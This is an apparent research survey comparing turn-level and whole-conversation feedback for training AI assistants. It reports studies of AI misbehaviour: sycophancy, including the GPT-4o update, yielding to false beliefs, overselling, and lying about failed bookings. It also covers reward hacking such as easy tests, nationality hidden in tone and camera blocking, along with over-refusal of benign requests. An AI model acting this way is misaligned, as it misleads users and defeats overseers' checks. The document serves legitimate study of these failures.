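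The assistants in the last three rows always asked a question, so those results concern only which question to ask. The researchers trained another version to decide whether to ask. With Llama 2, this version answered immediately 44% of the time and had an F1 of 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the decision was random at the same rate, so it had learned a little about when to ask, but much less than the main results might suggest.

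Human raters could use the same scheme, but each would have to answer every candidate question and then read another reply. *CollabLLM* (2025) extends the idea beyond one exchange by scoring a reply on simulated versions of the rest of the conversation.

### Becoming useful again after a misunderstanding

An assistant can also misread a request as harmful and refuse to help. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants start helping once the user explains. The researchers began with 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose, such as asking how to impersonate a public figure on social media for a marketing course. A language model wrote the user's later messages following a fixed plan. For each request, the researchers listed the harmless information the user needed, about 18 items on average, and counted how many items each of 14 models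 supplied.

| Conversation | Share of needed information supplied |
|---|---|
| First reply, purpose not stated | 11% to 38% |
| Single reply, purpose stated in the request | 25% to 72% |
| Several replies, user explains the purpose | 37% to 75% |
| Several replies, user never explains | 15% to 50% |

Thirteen of the 14 models supplied more items when the user explained the purpose later than when the user gave it at the start. The conversation total counts items from several replies, so this doesn't show that late explanations work better. In the last row, which is a fairer comparison, GPT-5.4 went from 31% in its first reply to 43% by the end if the user never explained the purpose, and to 65% if the user did.

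A rating of the first reply doesn't show whether the assistant will recover or keep refusing. Averaged turn scores can hide repetition. Suppose two replies each supply nine of the 18 items. The average turn score is 50% whether the second reply repeats the first nine items or supplies the other nine. The conversation as a whole scores 50% in the first case and 100% in the second. Zheng and colleagues found that some models did repeat earlier answers. A turn-level rater could catch this too, but only if asked about repetition.

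The conversation total can also obscure harm. After explanations, Qwen3-Next-80B was the most useful model, supplying 75% of the information, but its average harm score rose from 1.5 to 3.9 on a five-point scale where 4 or more counts as harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied only 50%, and its harm score rose from 1.5 to 2.1. Each conversation is scored by its worst reply, so harm scores would tend to rise with length anyway. Even so, a developer who compared the models only on usefulness would choose the riskier one.

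### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that month. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

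OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. In the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

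A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering reply 0.6 points ahead. If users' ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, flattery wins when

0.6w > 0.4(1 − w)

which is true once w exceeds 0.4. The same ratings could do little harm at a weight of 0.1 and change the model's behaviour at 0.5.

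A thumbs-up on a ChatGPT reply is a turn-level rating by a participant, so the case fits the worry that such ratings reward flattery. But neither account isolates the effect of the unit. OpenAI changed several things together, and it didn't report training another version on the same users' ratings of whole conversations. Users who enjoy agreement might have rated agreeable conversations highly too. Ratings of whole conversations can also be "short-term", since a user who rates a ten-minute chat when it ends does so long before finding out whether the advice was good.

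Other measures of user opinion also failed to reveal the problem. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response.

Evidence from another assistant suggests that this wasn't limited to one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, the assistant emphatically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received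 thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate. This is a correlation, and users may rate such conversations highly for other reasons, but it suggests that user approval protects poorly against flattery.

### Flattery and yielding over many turns

Newer tests follow an assistant through longer conversations. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users in 390 scenarios that invite an assistant to flatter them or give way. Each conversation had five assistant replies. Eight recent models failed in 26% to 64% of the scenarios. The most common fault was giving way to pressure without new evidence, which occurred in 33% of conversations on average, while excessive praise or blame occurred in 16%. The researchers built two versions of every scenario and, where possible, kept one that made one of the models fail, so failure rates in everyday use are probably lower.

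Of the failures the automatic judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. This is weaker evidence of gradual drift than it may seem, because four of the five replies come after the first, so evenly spread failures would already give 80%. An assistant also has to take a position before it can abandon it. The result does show that testing only opening replies would miss most of these failures.

Instructing a model to put accuracy first can make it worse at acknowledging the user's feelings. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave models this instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64% to 7%. But in 110 other scenarios, which tested whether the assistant acknowledged the user's feelings, its failure rate rose from 5.5% to 42%. A prompt that asked for both honesty and warmth cut the first rate from 64% to 25% without increasing the second. A rating form that covers only flattery could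 likewise make models colder, whether annotators rate single turns or whole dialogues.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured whether an assistant gave in to a mistaken user, rather than whether it praised them. A simulated user argued for a false belief, such as that traffic lights weigh cars, for up to 25 turns. The conversation ended if the assistant stated the false belief as true. The last column in the table shows the calculated result if the risk of giving in were the same in every block of five turns as in the first.

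| Model | Yielded within 5 turns | Yielded within 25 turns | Expected at a constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 97% |

None of the models yielded more often than a constant risk per turn would predict, so repeated opportunities are enough to explain the increase. Resistance might still wear down without showing in these figures, because the assistants would yield first on the beliefs they found hardest to resist, which would make the later turns look safer.

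A rater who knew the facts could catch the model giving in to the mistaken user by judging that single reply, provided the context included the argument. The user would probably welcome the reply and might also give the whole conversation a high score. For this kind of flattery, who does the rating seems to matter more than how much of the conversation they rate.

### Why a final verdict encourages steering

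Suppose a user's final rating is U + B, where U is how good the conversation really was for the user and B is how far the assistant has biased the user's judgment. Training on that rating gives each reply credit for

change in expected U + change in expected B

The algorithm receives only the sum of U and B. In the dinner example, a question about the budget raises U because it leads to a better menu. An early remark that guests rarely care about dessert raises B because the user will then be happy with a poor dessert. The algorithm rewards both replies for raising the sum, so a longer unit can't reward foresight without also rewarding successful steering.

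If training rewards each reply only for its own rating, the assistant gains nothing by influencing the user to rate later replies more generously. It can still mislead the user within one reply. The incentive to influence later ratings depends on the training method as well as the label, because it returns if the algorithm adds up the ratings of all later turns.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, showed that a verdict at the end of a conversation can mislead. They trained two shopping assistants on a language model's choices between two finished conversations. For one assistant, the model chose straight after the simulated shopper's decision. For the other, it was first told whether the product met the shopper's needs. Two hundred people then shopped with one of the two assistants. They rated it at the end of the chat and again after buyers had learned whether their purchase was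 suitable.

| Measure | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on verdicts after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at the end of the chat, even though the one trained on immediate judgments had learned to oversell, for example by claiming that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. The labels were dialogue-level, but judging the whole conversation didn't prevent this because the information the judge needed only became available after the conversation ended.

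In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model on simulated users' approval and found more extreme behaviour. In one task, where the tool for booking trips failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but talked users out of travelling more often.

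In another task, users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying a drug. Users who did it had a good experience in the simulation, which raised their later ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the risks. This is close to the steering expected from the argument, because an earlier message changes the person who gives a later rating. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup was unrealistic.

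They also simulated a therapy chatbot where some users approved of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to recognize them from their background and give them that encouragement. It behaved normally with everyone else, so an average rating would hardly reveal the problem.

But these conversations had only one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training. Their results show that training on approval can teach a model to manipulate users. It is plausible that longer units make this worse, but that has not yet been shown.

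### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to reward useful early steps without rewarding an assistant for influencing its later scores. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, judges how much each step is likely to help later. Training then maximizes only the reward for that step:

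ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's estimate of the later benefit

The estimate must not depend on what happens afterwards. A question about the budget earns credit if the overseer can see why it will help, but making the user easier to persuade earns none unless the overseer mistakes it for help.

Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the coding task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and part of its reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but too easy. The ordinarily trained model earned a higher reward than the MONA model but did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

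In the second task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text whether to approve it. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in its tone, for example by describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

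The third task was a simple grid world where an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports from the original project's released results that agents did this in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and never with MONA. The MONA agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time, but its overseer had perfect foresight. Heath replaced the overseer with a model trained to judge the steps. The best run still had no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs were far shorter than the originals, so better training might close much of that gap.

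Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Liang and colleagues about showing outcomes to the judge. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulated outcome is safe because it doesn't depend on the hopes the assistant has raised. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan task, where a fixed copy of the model made the decision and the summary was rewarded according to the result. The hidden references to nationality returned, because the assistant could still influence the copy. Simulated outcomes can therefore remove the reward for false promises and still leave an incentive to influence whoever acts in the simulation. The labels that Zhang, Knox and Choi used for clarifying questions also depend on simulated outcomes, but a known correct answer and a single extra exchange give the assistant little opportunity for steering.

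Even with a good overseer, MONA stops the assistant from learning strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee, including harmless ones. In Google's tutoring experiment, labels based on a reply's predicted effect led to weaker teachers than labels on whole lessons, which hints at how large this loss could be. But the judge in that experiment would have counted successful steering as good teaching. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and they state that it can't prevent flattery within a single reply. None of their tasks was an ordinary conversation with a person.

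### Behaviours and units compared

In the table, E marks entries based on experiments, often with simulated users or AI judges, and A marks entries based on argument. Pacing is how the assistant spreads information over the conversation, and the evidence on it comes from ComperDial.

| Behaviour | Single-reply rating | Turn-level rating | Dialogue-level rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local errors | E: catches more of them when the rater sees enough context | E: clearly separated a coherent chatbot from an incoherent one | E: separated the same two chatbots less clearly |
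| Contradiction | A: catches it if the context includes the earlier statement | E: specific labels separated five of six pairs of chatbots | E: consistency scores separated two of the six |
| Asking first | E: labels that ignored the next exchange favoured less useful questions | A: undervalues a question unless the rater foresees its benefit | A: can reward a question that leads to a better result |
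| Recovery from error | A: can reward it only if the context contains the error | A: identifies the reply that put things right | E: revealed recovery that first replies couldn't show |
| Pacing | A: favours giving all the information at once | E: raters accepted long replies one at a time | E: raters marked down some dialogues with constantly long replies |
| Flattery | E: simulated users' approval of one reply taught stronger agreement | A: thumbs-up data may have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery | A: a flattered user may also approve of the whole conversation |
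| Steering | E: simulated approval taught manipulation within one reply | E: foresighted step rewards prevented multi-step tricks in three tasks outside ordinary chat | E: immediate verdicts taught a shopping assistant to oversell; A: longer conversations give more room for steering |

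## Combining turn ratings with an overall judgment

No single unit suits every behaviour, so some projects collect both labels on individual replies and a judgment of the whole conversation. They hope to learn whether a conversation went well and which replies were responsible. Anthropic's red-teaming data was an early hybrid, although its developers trained the reward model only on the turn comparisons. More recent hybrids differ mainly in which judgment the rater gives first and how much the second depends on it.

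### Two levels of labels in InterMT

*InterMT* is a dataset of conversations that mix text and images. For example, a user might upload a picture of a cake, ask for a better design and then ask to see the result. Language models wrote both sides of each conversation and used other software to create, edit or find the images, so the people who supplied the 32,459 preference labels were judging conversations they had not taken part in.

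The conversations form trees, each starting from one of 15,604 opening questions. Models wrote at least ten possible replies to each question, and the researchers usually kept two to four. A model playing the user then wrote follow-up questions to each kept reply, and the process repeated. The same data can therefore supply both turn comparisons, between replies that share a context, and conversation comparisons, between complete paths that may share only the opening question.

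Suppose two replies are kept for each question, each reply gets one follow-up question, and a conversation lasts five turns. The tree then contains 2⁵ = 32 complete conversations and 31 pairs of alternative replies (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). It also contains 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of conversations that differ from the first reply onwards. But these pairs reuse the same 32 conversations, so they provide much less evidence than 256 unrelated pairs would.

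Thirty full-time workers first scored each turn from 0 to 3 on four qualities and chose the better of two turns. They then used those turn labels to score the whole conversation on five qualities and choose the better of two conversations.

| Unit | Qualities scored |
|---|---|
| Turn | Match between text and images, image quality, fit with the earlier conversation, text quality |
| Conversation | Awareness of context, helpfulness and completeness, crucial steps, match between text and images throughout, consistent visual style |

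A quality-control team reviewed the labels and sent those with low agreement back to be rated again. The researchers also checked 20% of the data themselves.

Raters agreed on 82.8% to 86.3% of scores for the turn qualities and 80.6% to 83.7% for the conversation qualities. The averages, 84.8% and 82.2%, suggest that whole conversations were only slightly harder to agree on, but these raw percentages aren't corrected for chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the same text-quality score as the human raters 82.7% of the time, close to the 86.3% agreement between people, yet its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.17. Agreement can be high and correlation low when most replies get the same score, so the human percentages don't show how well raters could tell good replies from bad ones.

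Raters also wrote down their reasons, criticisms and suggested improvements. The researchers say that this raised agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the gains in their figures are only 1.7 to 4.6 points on the three qualities they measured. The largest gain was for crucial steps, where agreement rose from 83.7% to 88.3%.

### Good replies in a conversation that misses the aim

Scores for image quality and for the match between text and images were positively correlated, at up to 0.81. This held within turns and between turn and conversation scores. The researchers think people need to see an image clearly before they can judge whether it fits the text. A halo effect could produce the same correlation, since a rater who dislikes a picture may mark it down on both questions. Among the conversation scores, helpfulness correlated strongly with context awareness and image consistency.

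Turn scores were a less reliable guide to whether the conversation achieved what the user wanted. Plausible replies could each score well while the conversation drifted from the user's aim, changed visual style or left out a crucial step. In an example from the annotation guidelines, the assistant should help the user draw a cat by sketching the outline, refining the face, adjusting the proportions and then adding colour. If the assistant never mentions the proportions, each reply may still be clear and well illustrated, and there is no reply to which an annotator could attach a label for the missing step.

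Averaged turn ratings can miss a user's overall opinion for the same reason, as they did in the Alexa chats. *InterMT*'s procedure probably makes the two levels look more alike than they are, because the same rater gave both sets of labels and based the second on the first, so the differences that remain are more convincing.

### Predicting preferences from a prefix or a chain

The researchers trained reward models on two kinds of preferences, using the Bradley–Terry formula for both. A prefix preference compares two replies to the same conversation so far. A chain preference compares two complete conversations that start from the same question. In a chain preference, the later user messages and images can also differ, so the model has to learn which differences affected the preference.

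The researchers tested two fairly small models that can read images, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, on a tenth of the data, with opening questions the models had not seen in training. Modelling turn preferences worked better than modelling conversation preferences directly.

A model trained on conversation preferences could also predict turn preferences, and the reverse was possible but harder. The researchers suggest that overall preferences reflect a user's stable aims, while turn preferences depend more on the immediate context. But the two directions were tested on different labels. If turn preferences are simply easier to predict, the model trained on conversations had the easier test, and its advantage would show little about which labels are more useful for training.

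Labels from early turns also helped predict preferences at later ones. Training on more early turns improved these predictions, but the benefit shrank for turns further ahead. A project that can't label every turn could therefore start with the early ones, though it would still need some labels from late in long conversations.

### Why conversation preferences can still train a better assistant

In Google's tutoring experiment, training on conversation preferences produced better teachers than training on turn preferences. This need not contradict *InterMT*, which measured how well a reward model predicted people's choices, whereas Google measured how well an assistant performed after training. The two measures can favour different labels, because a label that is easy to predict can still teach the wrong behaviour.

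In the dinner example, 70% of raters prefer the immediate menu when they compare first replies, but 60% prefer the finished conversation that began with the budget question. A reward model that always predicts the majority preference will match 70% of the turn labels but only 60% of the conversation labels. The turn labels look better by this measure, but an assistant trained on them would learn to skip the useful question.

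The labels also came from different sources. Google's labels came from Gemini Ultra, while *InterMT*'s came from people who read conversations with more than five images on average. Human conversation labels may be noisier, and so harder for any model to predict. Google's simulated lessons also suited conversation-level training because early replies mattered so much.

### Marking the part that decided the verdict

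In a hybrid, the rater can give one overall verdict and mark the part that decided it, without having to score replies that made no difference. In the dinner example, the rater would choose Assistant A and mark Assistant B's almond cake. The learning system could then assign most of the penalty to the cake.

Karalus developed a way to train on such marks. A simulated rater compared two clips of a simulated robot, each up to 50 time steps long, and marked the important steps in both. The method calculates how much a small change at each step would affect the reward model's score. Training then tries to make the score depend more on the marked steps and less on the others, by reducing

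total loss = preference loss + 0.25 × marking loss + 0.23 × sparsity loss

The preference loss is high when the model favours the wrong clip. The marking loss is high when the steps that influence the score don't match the marks, and the sparsity loss is high when many steps have a strong influence. A mark records only that a step mattered, so the model still has to learn from the verdicts whether such a step was good or bad.

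With an error-free rater and 700 comparisons, the robots learned faster on average with marks in all three tasks, but the difference was statistically significant only in the task with a hopping robot. Final performance was the same with or without marks. Karalus also gave the simulated rater five kinds of human-like flaw, and the marks produced a statistically significant improvement in quite a few of these tests.

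The simulated marks were probably better than a person's would be, because a program derived them from a robot controller that had already learned the task. They also took no human time. If a person needs four seconds to choose between two clips and four more to mark them, the marks save time only if they cut the number of comparisons by more than half. Karalus acknowledges the extra mental effort but suggests that raters may find explaining a choice less frustrating than giving only a preference.

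### Can people find the decisive step?

Marks can mislead a learning system if raters put them in the wrong place. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 22 computer science students look for the step that caused an AI agent to fail. The dataset has 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 recorded steps each, on tasks such as repairing software, planning trips and using websites.

The students had to find the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agents never repaired. Later steps that only repeated the error or passed it on didn't count. If one agent gave a faulty instruction and another followed it, the instruction was the cause. In one run, an agent treated a nightly hotel price as the price for two nights. A later check corrected the budget for food and activities but left the hotel total wrong, so an annotator had to look back past the check to find the original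 mistake.

For some runs, more than one student gave a label independently, which produced 310 pairs of labels.

| Distance between the two chosen steps | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% |
| 1 to 5 steps | 10.0% |
| 6 to 20 steps | 11.6% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% |

Two random choices from a run of typical length would match less than 1% of the time, so the students agreed far more often than chance. But when they disagreed, their choices were more than 20 steps apart almost two-thirds of the time. If they had only been unsure exactly where an error began, most of the gaps would have been small. More likely, they had different explanations for the failure, or one of them had missed an earlier error. They agreed on which agent was responsible more often, in 66.1% of pairs.

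We can roughly estimate how reliable one student's mark is. Suppose each student finds the true step with probability p, independently of the other, and two wrong answers never match. Then they agree with probability p² = 0.403, so p is about 0.63. With three students, at least two would find the true step about 70% of the time. The real accuracy is lower if the same later step sometimes misleads both students.

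Zhang and colleagues had two experts settle disagreements using the original records, and they excluded 60 of 1,200 runs after a final review for reasons such as unresolved ambiguity. Automation wouldn't have removed the need for this work, since the researchers' own method, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact reference step in only 24.1% of runs.

The students knew that each run had failed and only had to find where it went wrong. Someone comparing two chats must also decide which is better, but has far fewer replies to check if each chat has only six. Agreement on the decisive turn of a short chat could therefore be much higher than 40%. The result is more worrying for long agent runs, where a single overall verdict is least informative and good turn labels would help most.

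When raters blame different steps, a developer could divide the blame among those steps according to how many raters chose each one. Training would then reflect the raters' uncertainty instead of treating one person's guess as fact.

### Giving the verdict first

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reversed the order used in *InterMT*. Annotators read the complete record of an AI agent using a computer or phone, including every screenshot, and first decided whether it had completed the task. If it had, they scored its efficiency and how closely its actions followed the user's intent, each as 0, 0.5 or 1. If it had failed, they recorded one or more types of error. Planning and reasoning errors, the most common, appeared in 86% of failed runs.

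This saves time because annotators don't score the efficiency of failed runs, and it keeps points for neat work from hiding a failure. However, the form doesn't show which of two failed runs came closer to success. It also collects no error types for successful runs, even if the agent made serious mistakes and then corrected them. The error types explain why a run failed but don't identify the step where it went wrong, so they help less with credit assignment than a mark on the right step would.

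Three annotators judged each of 1,128 runs and were unanimous on 75%. Two senior reviewers discussed the other 282 and decided each verdict together. The researchers removed 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 1,019. The process, including extra checks on hard cases, took about 800 hours of human work, or about 43 minutes for each of the 1,128 runs.

Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" alpha of 0.797. The ordinary formula gives a lower figure. If three people are unanimous on 75% of yes-or-no questions, two of them disagree 16.7% of the time on average. About 43% of the final runs were successes, so random labels would disagree 49% of the time, and

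α = 1 − 0.167 / 0.49 ≈ 0.66

Even 0.66 is much higher than most of the figures for conversation ratings. Whether an agent completed a task is probably a more definite question than how good a chat was.

AI judges also did better on the verdict than on the quality scores. The best of 27 models gave the correct verdict for 89.7% of runs. For the quality scores, the researchers measured accuracy separately for each level and averaged the results, so that a judge couldn't do well by always giving the most common score. The best results were 71.4% for efficiency, where guessing among three levels would give 33%, and 58.7% for following the user's intent, where guessing would give 50% because annotators had used only two levels in the final data. A project that can safely automate the overall verdict may still need people for the quality scores.

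### When quality scores favour the wrong agent

Tidy work can also score well on a rating form without solving the user's problem. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine agents on 2,620 conversations each. In every conversation, a simulated user made three requests, and the first request left out details that the agent had to ask for.

An AI judge decided whether the agent had completed each request. The judge also scored the whole conversation on five qualities, and the researchers combined these scores into one quality score. They weighted correctness at 30%; consistency, relevance and efficiency at 20% each; and adaptability at 10%. The table shows four of the nine agents, with their ranks among all nine.

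| Agent | Quality score | Requests completed | Conversations with all three completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 (1st) | 56.3% (8th) | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 (2nd) | 69.6% (1st) | 39.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.759 (3rd) | 67.5% (3rd) | 36.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 (7th) | 67.9% (2nd) | 37.7% |

The rank correlation between quality and completed requests was only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls, which probably helped it earn the highest efficiency score, but it often failed to get what the user had asked for. In one conversation, it scored 0.925 for quality but failed all three requests.

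The weights explain part of the mismatch. Leaving out efficiency and keeping the other weights in proportion moved Claude Opus 4.8 into first place and raised the rank correlation to about 0.52. The rule for combining the three requests mattered much less. Ranking agents by the share of requests completed gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of conversations with no failures (correlation 0.97).

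*ToolTurns* doesn't show that turn labels are worse than dialogue labels. The quality score covered the whole conversation, while each success label covered one request, so the mismatch came from what the judge was asked. Some of it may also be judging error, since the judge's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.68 for success and 0.53 for quality. Gholami and colleagues also note that the judge saw only the tool results for the current request, so it may have wrongly failed some agents that reused earlier information. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on nine agents.

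### Which question should come first?

None of these studies directly compared scoring turns first with giving the overall judgment first. Scoring turns first makes raters pay attention to every reply, but the overall judgment may then become little more than an average of the turn scores. Giving the overall judgment first avoids this, but raters may then adjust their turn scores to justify it.

*InterMT* offers weak evidence for rating turns first. When AI judges had to identify the crucial steps in a conversation, the better ones tended to assess each turn before reaching an overall conclusion. But the models chose this approach themselves, and stronger models may have been more likely to choose it.

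In a live chat, a participant can score each reply as it arrives, give an overall judgment at the end, and then mark the turns that decided it. For example, a participant planning a menu might give Assistant A's question about the budget a 3, then mark it as decisive once the menu turns out well. The developer should keep both labels, because the difference between them shows what the participant couldn't foresee when scoring the reply.

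When raters work from a finished transcript, the right order depends on which label needs to be independent of the other. If the overall judgment does, raters should give it first. If the turn scores do, the interface should reveal one reply at a time so that the ending can't influence them. A developer could also randomly assign half the raters to each order and check whether the labels change.

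### One rater or two?

One rater can give both the turn ratings and the overall judgment after a single reading, but that person's strictness and general impression will affect both. Using separate raters avoids this but requires more reading.

Suppose it takes five minutes to read a conversation, three to label its turns and one to give an overall verdict. For 100 conversations, having the same rater do both tasks for each conversation would take 900 minutes. Splitting the tasks between two raters would take 1,400, because both would have to read the conversation. A compromise is to have one rater do both tasks and a second give an independent verdict on 20 of the conversations. This would take 1,020 minutes and let the developer estimate how much of the agreement between turn labels and verdicts comes from using the same rater.

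Only the person who gave a verdict can say which part of the dialogue decided it, but several people can independently judge which step caused a run to fail. Zhang and colleagues asked which step caused the failure, and their agreement figures show why one person's answer may not be enough for a long run.

### How much weight should each label have?

A conversation with six turn labels and one verdict gives turns six-sevenths of the influence if training treats every label equally. Longer conversations tilt the balance further. A developer can prevent this by averaging the turn losses within each conversation before combining them:

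total loss = conversation loss + λ × average turn loss

Here λ controls the influence of the turn labels. With λ = 1, the two levels have equal weight however long the conversation is. The best value probably depends on the task, so a developer could train several versions and have people compare complete conversations with each one. Choosing the value that best predicts existing labels would take less work, but it could favour turn labels simply because they are easier to predict.

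For evaluation, it is usually better to report the two results separately than to pool them, as Facebook's researchers did. When a task has a clear outcome, the developer can rank systems by success first and use quality scores only to rank those with similar success rates. GPT-5.4-mini wouldn't have come first in *ToolTurns* under that rule.

### What to do when the labels conflict

A conflict between levels can be a rating mistake, but it can also be the information that a hybrid is meant to collect.

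| Conflict | Possible causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn scores well, but the verdict is bad | A missing step, a fault spread over several replies or an overlooked mistake | Ask the rater to mark the decisive turn or choose "no single turn" |
| One turn scores badly, but the verdict is good | The assistant recovered, or the reply became useful later | Keep the first score and ask for another with the ending visible |
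| Two raters give opposite verdicts | An oversight, an unclear request or different tastes | Have reviewers discuss it, and keep both verdicts if the difference is one of taste |

Automatically changing turn scores to match the overall judgment would remove the evidence of recovery and foresight. Deleting every conversation where the two conflict would be just as harmful, because in most of the remaining ones the overall judgment would add nothing to the turn scores.

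Sun and colleagues used disagreements between raters to build a harder test for AI judges. They re-examined 373 candidate runs, most of which had divided their annotators, corrected 18 wrong verdicts, and kept 284 runs for the test. The best judge's accuracy fell from 89.7% on the full set to 69.7% on the hard cases. Discarding the disputed runs would have made this weakness less visible.
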